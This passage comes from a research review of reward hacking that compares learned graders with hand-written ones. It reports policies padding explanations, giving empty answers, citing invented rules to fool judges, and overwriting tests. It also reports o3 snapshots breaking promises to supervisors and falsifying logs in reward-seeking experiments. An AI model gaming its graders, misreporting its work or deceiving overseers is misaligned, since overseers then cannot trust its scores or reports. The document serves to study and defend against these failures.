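| Grader | Flaw | Chance of preferring the worse of two explanations | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.22 |
| Recall only | Has no penalty for irrelevant features | 19% | 0.18 |
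| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 45% | 0.16 |
| Random noise | Misreads whether each feature was cited 15% of the time | 19% | 0.21 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell related features apart | 4% | 0.05 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the system's rules | 7% | 0.01 |
| Model judge | Uses Claude Haiku to pick out the cited features | 9% | 0.01 |

The model exploited only the first two graders, both by citing more features. Its explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the padding. The outcome-only grader failed differently. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so all eight responses in a group usually got the same score, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

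The judge scored too high at the start, averaging 0.88 when the true reward was 0.73. This did little harm because the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly. The researchers therefore recommend measuring how often a grader prefers the worse of two answers before using the grader for training.

The paper also concludes that graders that overrate answers do more damage than graders that underrate them. The table shows little evidence of this, since the sufficiency grader and the noisy one made ranking errors about equally often and lowered performance by about the same amount. The difference appears only after adjusting for the steps that produced no update. It is clearer in a replication with different software, where the sufficiency grader lowered performance by 0.08 to 0.09 in matched runs and the noisy one by 0.01 to 0.02. Across all ten replication runs, however, the sufficiency grader's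 effect ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, less than half as large as in the original experiment, and several planned tests did not reveal why.

Both exploited graders were hand-written formulas, and the only learned grader was harmless. This is weak evidence that judges are safe, because this judge only had to notice which features an explanation mentioned, a program calculated the score, and there was only one run. But the experiment does show that a formula can be worse than a judge on the same task if the formula gives its highest scores to bad answers that the policy can easily produce.

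### A checker that reads two digits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026) analyses a simpler case, in which a checker accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. If p is the share of responses it accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the average reward is p, but the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the average reward rises by a third while the share of correct responses falls from 42% to 40%.

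Whether q grows depends on how the responses are related inside the policy. Call the correct responses G, the wrong but accepted ones H and the rejected ones N. For each group, let s be the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the log probability of that group fastest. Under idealized training in very small steps, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

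The second term is never negative, and it arises because wrong accepted responses contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if learning to write correct responses instead of rejected ones also favours the wrong accepted ones. If it is negative enough, q shrinks even though the checker rewards correct and wrong accepted responses equally. This may be why the wrong programs in Zhang's coding experiment didn't spread.

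The paper also proves that the training record can't reveal these errors. A log of 1,000 accepted responses would be identical whether all of them were right or 400 were wrong, since the checker returns 1 either way. No automatic monitor that uses only the log can tell the two cases apart, however much data it has. The theorem assumes that the monitor has no other information about what a correct answer looks like. A person who reads the responses usually has such information and can see, for example, that a bare heading is not an answer.

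To test this with a language model, the researchers asked a 0.5-billion-parameter model to convert a row of six digits using a replacement table. For example, if the table replaces 1 with 12 and 2 with 21, then 121122 becomes 122112122121. The checker reads only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contains a hint, such as 211121221221, which earns full reward if copied because its last two digits are right, even though the first ten contain errors.

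The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, so it had learned to copy before reinforcement learning began. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, up from 69.5%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

They then repeated the training with audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct. They used the audited answers to estimate which changes to the model would make wrong accepted answers more common. They removed the part of this estimate that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and subtracted the rest from each update. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter (about 72 answers per run). Without the removal step, the model learned more slowly at first but ended slightly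 higher, at 98.4% with every accepted answer audited and 96.1% with a quarter audited.

Audits can correct both specification error and grader error, provided that the auditor knows what the designers wanted. But an auditor watching the robot hand from the same camera angle would have passed the same false grasps. Auditing only accepted answers also can't find correct answers that the grader rejects, such as the names of former capitals that two models learned to withhold under strict judges. Audits also need to cover a wide range of responses. In a simulation where they covered only a small fixed set, wrong responses remained common.

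### Seven cases side by side

| Case | Grader | Specification error | Grader error | Visible in advance? | How people noticed | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat and brick | Hand-written formula | Paid for targets, or for the height of one face | None | Yes, with knowledge of the environment | Watching the behaviour | A new formula for the brick; OpenAI reports no repair for the boat |
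| Atari agents and GPT-4o | Rewards learned from people | Too much weight on pleasing users (GPT-4o) | Reward for near misses (Atari) | Weights yes, near misses no | True game score fell; GPT-4o flattered users after release | Fresh labels; a rollback that partly worked |
| Overoptimization curve | Reward models trained on a larger model's labels | None, by design | High scores for unfamiliar responses | No | Gold score fell | More labels and larger reward models delayed it |
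| Train puzzles | Program | Tested the listed trains, not the general rule | None | Yes | A second check with new names | Training with the second check |
| Empty answers | Judge with a reference answer | Small: accepted lucky guesses | Accepted answers with no content | Not from its instructions, but a blank test answer would have shown it | Responses shrank to a few words | Retraining on truncated answers |
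| Invented rules | Judge that reasons | None that explains the refusals | Top marks for refusing | No | Reading the responses | Nothing tried so far |
| Medical and science rubrics | Judge with written criteria | Few penalties for errors or padding | Credit for half-met criteria | Criteria yes, marking errors no | Stronger judges, with and without the rubric | A stronger judge for the marking; a new reward for the criteria |

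In every case, a search for higher scores on a proxy eventually exploited a gap between the proxy and the intended goal. People could never see the problem from the training score alone. They found it through something the score left out, such as a video, a second check or the text of the responses.

Which repair worked mostly depended on the type of error. Rewriting the formula helped when it rewarded the wrong thing, and better labels or a better judge helped when the criteria were sound but the grader misapplied them. The rubrics needed both kinds of repair. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. It probably would have, but switching to a learned reward would also have made the boat's training vulnerable to the errors in the second row.

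### Differences that hold

Before training, a designer can find the fault in a hand-written formula by reading it, but can find a learned grader's faults only by giving it test answers, as Arunkumar V and colleagues did with theirs. Testing catches only the faults that somebody thinks to test for. For example, the repaired empty-answer judge still accepted some new phrases.

Shared faults are also harder to find in learned graders than in hand-written ones. Padding worked on both the sufficiency and the recall-only formulas, and anyone who reads them can see why, because neither subtracts anything for irrelevant features. But nobody could have known from inspecting gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 that the same policy would fool both. A second program is therefore a more useful check on the first than a second judge is on another judge, at least when someone has compared the two programs.

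Only a language-model judge takes its instructions and the response it grades in the same form, as text. A response can therefore contain something that works like an instruction. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the refusals did this by citing an invented policy and then declaring that they complied with it.

Judges can also be fooled without persuasion. Huang and colleagues attacked judges with gibberish and empty symbols, as well as with instructions addressed to the judge and explanations of supposed answers. Judges that generate text were highly vulnerable to these attacks overall. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to sort right answers from wrong ones learns to ignore irrelevant wording, while a model trained to write text stays sensitive to it.

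### Differences that don't

Learned graders can suffer from specification error as well as grader error. In both the rubric and GPT-4o cases, people chose what to reward and chose badly. Hand-written rewards can also cause true quality to fall. The digit checker, which is a few lines of code, produced a much steeper fall than any reward model described here.

Policies attack hand-written graders as well as learned ones. Coding agents have overwritten tests and replaced scoring functions, which is a more direct attack than anything the refusing policy did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test suite. Such attacks depend on whether the policy can access the grader, and a program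 running on the same computer is often easier to access than a judge running elsewhere.

### Is the policy an adversary?

An ordinary search can produce behaviour that looks hostile. The boat found the lagoon without knowing that anyone was scoring it. Even the refusals could have come about this way, with the training algorithm tailoring them to the judge. If one response in a few thousand happened to cite a policy and the judge scored it highly, training would have made such responses more common, and variations that scored higher still would then have displaced the rest.

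An adversary in a stronger sense would have beliefs about its grader and act on them. If such a policy were convinced that its grader now rewarded the opposite behavior, it would change its behavior to win the grader's approval, whereas a policy that had only acquired a habit would carry on as before.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this in July 2026. They call the second kind of behaviour reward-seeking. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. Because of this, the model does not follow the user's request.

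Telling a model what its grader rewards is a poor way to test it, because a capable model may not believe the claim or may suspect that it is being tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated the desired belief as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

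They started with harmless points of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact one-line expression called a comprehension. Teaching the model only that the grader rewards comprehensions would prove little, since it might conclude that users like them too. Each model therefore learned two opposed beliefs at once:

- One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
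- Another copy learned that the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.

About 4,600 documents supported each belief. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 40 percentage points. A negative gap would mean the model's behaviour favours users. The researchers usually report the gap in log-odds, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

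They also set the grader, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another. Doing this with three points of style took 36 trained copies for each version of the model.

### What changed during o3's training

The versions were four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and the EU law changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew in two of the four main tests, while results were mixed in the other two.

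Another experiment concerned honesty instead of programming style. To complete a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then use it anyway.

| Belief taught to the model | Early snapshot broke its promise | Late snapshot broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
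| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late snapshot had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly stop, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

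The researchers checked their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The measurement mostly identified the right aim, except that the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained until they cheated by editing their tests. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

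The main limitation is that the trend comes from a single training run of one model, measured mostly on short programming tasks. Training on documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody measured. Some documents may have been more convincing than others, which could bias any single gap but can't easily explain why the gap grew, since every snapshot was trained on the same documents. The researchers also checked whether later snapshots learned better from the documents and found that this didn't account for the change. They had to adjust the method extensively before it worked, so a result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret.

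With those reservations, the study is good evidence that a policy can learn to seek reward, but it doesn't show that the policies in the seven cases did. Nobody has run this test on the small models that learned to write bare headings or invented rules, and a model can learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without learning to seek high scores in general. Reward-seeking also isn't hostile in itself, since a policy that seeks high scores from an accurate grader will behave well as long as it expects to be graded.

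### Consequences for each kind of grader

The evidence is most direct for programs that test code, because the documents described this kind of grader. A program applies a definite rule, so a reward-seeking policy that can read it can determine exactly what earns reward. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 snapshots looked for or read the grader in up to a third of runs. Keeping the tests out of reach prevents the policy from reading them, but it can still guess what they contain.

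A learned reward model has no written rule for a policy to read, so the policy has to get information about what it rewards from elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by Marks and colleagues, who used invented documents to teach models what reward models score highly, and the models then behaved accordingly. If a real document describing a reward model's quirks ends up in a policy's training data, the policy might start exploiting them without first finding them by trial and error.

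The study casts some doubt on fixing judges by changing their instructions. Telling a judge to penalize self-praise may teach a reward-seeking policy only that this judge penalizes it, and the policy can then try another argument. This is an inference, since the study involved no policy trained against a judge.

Even a grader with no errors would give the same score to a policy that seeks reward and one that wants what its designers want, so its scores would not lead training to favour the second. The record of o3's training fits this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model reasoned more and more about how its tasks were scored or monitored during a stretch of training in which successful reward hacking remained very rare.

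Later training, which included alignment training, reduced the model's reasoning about graders far more in one test than in another. In a test where the model could tell the truth or falsify a log, the share of responses containing this reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, the share of responses containing the reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model in the first test began acting well for better reasons or only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

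## Do learned graders need a class of their own?

The definition of specification gaming refers to the literal specification of an objective. For the boat, that can only be the scoring rule, which people had written down and which also produced the score. The judge that accepted a bare heading was given written instructions to reject incomplete answers. The heading breaks those instructions but still gets full marks, so it counts as specification gaming only if "specification" means the score rather than the instructions.

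Krakovna and colleagues, who defined specification gaming, use "task specification" broadly to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. They count a reward model that learned the wrong thing as one possible cause of gaming. On this reading, the failures of learned graders can be specification gaming, but they may still differ enough from those of hand-written rewards, such as the boat's, to need their own class within it.

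### Sorting by cause

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) comes close to giving learned graders a class of their own. It lists six sources of reward hacking, one of which it calls abstract rewards. If a reward depends on an abstract concept, a neural network may have to learn that concept, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples, which are inputs that cause them to make large errors. A learned reward may be open to hacking if it is far too high in even one of the many directions in which outputs can vary.

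They also suggest addressing this source by training the network on such counterexamples. Zhao and colleagues did much the same when they retrained their judge on truncated answers. For bugs, Amodei and colleagues recommend careful engineering, such as testing the code and isolating the agent from its reward signal. But their six sources overlap. A policy that exploits a reward model illustrates both the network's vulnerability to counterexamples and Goodhart's law, which is another of the six.

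*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) covers only rewards learned from people. It distinguishes reward models that are given a misspecified problem from those that generalize badly. The problem is misspecified if, for example, one reward function has to represent many people who disagree. In the studies the paper cites, labellers agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. A model can generalize badly even when every label is correct. This distinction is close to the one between specification error and grader error.

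The form of the labels can also cause a specification error. Suppose option A is always worth 1 point to a labeller. Option B is worth 10, but the labeller notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it at 0. The labeller then prefers A in 60% of comparisons, and even a flawless reward model trained on those comparisons will rank A above B.

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) place several stages between a designer's wishes and an agent's behaviour, and match most of the gaps between stages to a variant of Goodhart's law.

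| Gap | Example | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Between what the designer wants and the best reward that the chosen formalism can express | A formalism too simple for the goal | Regressional |
| Between that best reward and the one the designer states | The boat circling the lagoon | Extremal |
| Between the stated reward and the code that runs | An agent using a bug to overwrite its reward | Causal |
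| Between the code and the agent's behaviour | Unsafe exploration | None; they treat it as a robustness problem |

A judge has no obvious place in this scheme. If its instructions are the stated reward and its neural network is the code that runs, the bare heading belongs in the third gap, with agents that overwrite their rewards. The remedies that Krakovna and Kumar describe for that gap remove the incentive to tamper, but a policy that writes two words hasn't tampered with anything. If the network itself is the stated reward, the heading belongs in the second gap with the boat. That fits the behaviour better but leaves no place for the instructions, which are needed to show that the judge made a mistake.

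### Sorting by what the policy exploits

Other classifications sort failures by what the policy targets. Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. An input that fools a reward model counts as gaming, as does the boat's circling, because a better reward function would in principle solve both. Tampering may need different protection, such as more secure software and hardware. Both learned and hand-written graders can be gamed or tampered with.

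Wang and colleagues, the Fudan University group that defined the "proxy gap", use four levels:

- At the feature level, the policy exaggerates surface traits such as length or flattery.
- At the representation level, it takes shortcuts that the grader can't tell from real work, such as inventing the reasoning behind an answer.
- At the evaluator level, it exploits the blind spots of whatever does the grading.
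- At the environment level, it alters the tests, logs or cameras through which people observe it.

Wang and colleagues put reward models, judges and verifiers at the same evaluator level and write that the core instability is "not the specific reward source". But the typical settings they list for that level are all learned graders.

Two other schemes classify failures by something other than the kind of grader. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, draws on eleven datasets and sorts their contents into six kinds of behaviour, including reward tampering, deception and sycophancy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses two categories, flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, because the first requires a new reward and the second a change to the environment. It calls the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy".

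The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera shows how little these schemes agree. Krakovna and colleagues list it under inaccurate reward models. Casper and colleagues list it under problems with human feedback, because the labellers couldn't see enough. Gao and colleagues use it to illustrate a mismatch between labels and intent, and Wang and colleagues put "camera-angle hacks" at the environment level, along with agents that rewrite their tests. The disagreement isn't about what the hand did. Each group classifies by something different, such as which component was wrong or what the policy exploited.

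People also use "reward hacking" for finished models that cheat on a task, for instance by writing code that passes only the visible tests. None of the schemes based on graders can accommodate this second meaning. Such a model may have learned to cheat from a faulty grader, but sound training may also have made it so persistent that it cheats when it can't succeed honestly. Conversely, a chatbot that learned to flatter users has exploited its training reward without cheating on any task. *RH-Detect* can include both meanings because its categories describe only behaviour.

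### The case against a new class

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

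Switching from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these at 1 and 2. The proxy reverses the owner's ranking, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms produce such a reversal, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy includes.

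This definition does not depend on where the proxy came from. The robot would leave the same two rooms dirty whether an engineer wrote the attic-only reward or a neural network inferred it from the owner's past choices. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* similarly defines an accepted error as any response that satisfies the verifier but fails the intended task.

Training against a learned proxy also has similar effects to training against a hand-written one. Skalse and colleagues point out that the true reward can rise and then collapse with either, citing the Atari experiments for learned proxies and Pan and colleagues' simulators for hand-written ones. Gao and colleagues, who measured this rise and fall for reward models, call overoptimization a special case of specification gaming.

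*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* provides the best experimental support. In its experiments, a grader's ranking errors, its tendency to score too high or too low, and a short pilot run together predicted whether a policy would exploit the grader, stop learning or improve normally. The same kinds of outcome recurred in the replications. The researchers conclude that a policy exploits a grader that gives too high a score to any behaviour the policy can reach. This applies both to a language-model judge that favours headings and to a hand-written formula that doesn't penalise padding.

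Almost every proxy satisfies the definition, so the argument from the definition can't show that they all fail in the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if every policy is allowed, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, yet researchers still find it useful to discuss tampering separately because it may need different solutions.

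A shared curve is weak evidence for the same reason. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that a symptom such as overoptimization doesn't show which variant of Goodhart's law produced it.

### The case for a separate class

If tampering belongs in its own class because a better reward function doesn't stop it, the same argument applies to judges' errors, because a judge may misapply even better instructions. The judge that accepted the bare heading and the gold judge that praised invented rules both had instructions that ruled these out.

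Another difference is that copying a formula copies its loopholes, whereas giving the same instructions to a different model produces different loopholes. Zhao and colleagues gave several general-purpose models the same grading prompt and a response consisting only of the Chinese word for "solution". On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 68.0% of the time, GPT-4o 11.1% and o1 0.9%.

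A single judge can be just as erratic. Omni-Judge, a model built for grading, accepted a blank space as the answer to 49.9% of the same questions but a full stop to only 1.3%, a difference no one would write into a rule.

Retraining a judge can change its loopholes too. Lyu and colleagues compared a small judge with the model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning had raised its balanced accuracy on ordinary answers from 0.933 to 0.979, but it had also raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted a lone opening brace from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. Developers therefore need to retest a judge after updating it, even if its instructions haven't changed.

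Another argument for a separate class comes from Casper and colleagues, who call a problem "fundamental" if solving it fully would require a method other than learning from human feedback. They put both bad generalization and the hacking of imperfect reward models in that group. If they are right, developers who keep using this kind of grader can reduce these failures but can't eliminate them, whereas a programmer can permanently close a known loophole in a formula.

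One objection is that these differences are matters of degree. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests hand-written checkers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to see which ones it handles wrongly. It looks for defects such as accepting printed output as proof that a program works. Reading the code could reveal that defect, but engineers use fuzzing to find defects that readers miss, and it tests the checker much as Zhao and colleagues tested their judges.

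The methods for predicting exploitation are even more alike. Zhang studied test suites and Lyu and colleagues studied judges, but both sampled 16 responses per problem from the policy before reinforcement learning and looked for bad ones that the grader would accept. Different judge models can also share flaws, since the weak and strong judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared made similar mistakes.

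A more serious objection is that "learned" is the wrong dividing line, because the arguments for a separate class are about grader error. The ChatGPT update may have gone wrong only in rewarding popularity, which would make its failure the same kind as the boat's. The answer checker with the off-by-one bug was not learned, but it misapplied its own specification. A class based on grader error would therefore include some hand-written programs and exclude some reward models.

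### A second label instead of a class

The third option is to keep a single class and give each case two labels, one for the type of error and one for how the grader was built. Both labels are needed because the fix depends on both. If a program misapplies its specification, a programmer can correct the faulty line, but if a judge misapplies its specification, its developers have to retrain it and then check for new flaws. If the specification itself is wrong, either kind of grader needs new criteria.

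Labels also suit mixed rewards, which are common, because each component can have its own label. DeepSeek combined answer-checking programs with reward models, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used a model judge but had a program do the scoring. With exclusive classes, we would have to classify each of these graders as either learned or hand-written.

Ulurmak and Kurban organize the literature in a similar way. They sort studies into eight streams, and a study can belong to several. One stream covers specification gaming and reward overoptimization, and another covers the reliability of language-model judges, so a paper on policies that exploit a judge could appear in both.

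The weakness of this option is that identifying the type of error can take a lot of work, while recording how people built a grader is easy. Mahmoud and colleagues needed a panel of three leading models to separate the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. Most developers don't run such comparisons, so they would have to guess the label, and readers could easily mistake the guess for a finding. Even a comparison misses an error that the reference judge shares, as with the invented rules.

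### Four cases under three schemes

The table gives the advice that each scheme would offer an engineer in four of the cases.

| Case | One class for everything | Separate class for learned graders | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Close the gap between the score and the goal | Rewrite the formula | Specification error in a formula: reward finishing |
| Leaky coding tests | Close the gap between the score and the goal | Rewrite the tests | Specification error in a program: add tests |
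| Empty answers | Close the gap between the score and the goal | Retrain the judge | Grader error in a judge: retrain it on answers with no content |
| Medical rubrics | Close the gap between the score and the goal | Retrain or replace the judge | Both errors, in the criteria and the judge: penalize padding and mistakes, and use a better judge |

The advice in the first column is always correct and never specific. It does at least send the engineer to read the highest-scoring responses.

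Treating learned graders as a separate class leads to good advice in three of the cases, but to only half the necessary advice in the fourth, the medical rubrics. An engineer who followed it there would get a judge that made far fewer mistakes but would keep the faulty criteria.

Only the two labels lead to both repairs, so they are the most useful scheme for these four cases. But their advantage depends on a single case and on measurements that few developers have.

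Two careful people could still label the same failure differently. For the boat, one might blame the scoring rule (a flawed reward, in the terms of *AI Finds A Way*) and add points for finishing. The other might blame the lagoon, where the targets keep reappearing (a badly constrained environment), and stop them from coming back. Either repair might work, but changing only the lagoon would leave a reward that still ignores the finish.

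People can disagree about whether the specification in the coding example is the tests or the written exercise. If it is the tests, they ran exactly as written, and a wrong program passes because of an error in the specification. If it is the written exercise, the program passes because the tests, acting as the grader, misapply the specification. The disagreement has no practical consequences, because people on either side would add tests.

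They might also disagree about whether a particular program is wrong. Zhang estimates that between 36% and 61% of the disputed programs were faulty. In 313 of the 378 exercises, the larger test set shares no tests with the original, so it isn't simply a stricter version. Users have also reported wrong tests and wrong reference solutions in the larger set.

For the empty answers, the two people disagree about whether "specification" means the instructions or the score, but again they would both make the same repair.

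With rubrics, how engineers classify a failure can change how they fix it. If a judge gives credit for half-met criteria, an engineer who blames the judge would use a better one, while an engineer who blames the rubric would split those criteria into separate items. Weak and strong judges make similar mistakes, which gives some support to the second view. But Mahmoud and colleagues' main training runs differed only in subject and judge, so they don't show whether splitting the criteria would work.

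None of the three schemes shows which flaw to fix first, and the order of fixes can matter more than how the flaws are classified. *Wrong the Same Way* compared corrections that each removed the same number of a verifier's errors, and found that the resulting true accuracy could differ by up to 38 percentage points. It recommends checking whether the wrong answers that a verifier accepts are ones the model already gives to many different prompts.

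Lyu and colleagues rank tricks by multiplying how often the policy produces each one by how often the judge accepts it. They tested this rule in six additional runs, each with a policy that had learned two tricks. In four runs, the judge accepted one trick more often but the policy wrote the other much more often. In the remaining two, the policy wrote one trick slightly more often but the judge accepted the other about three times as often. The trick with the higher product won in all six runs. In the first four, testing only the judge would have led an engineer to start with the wrong flaw.
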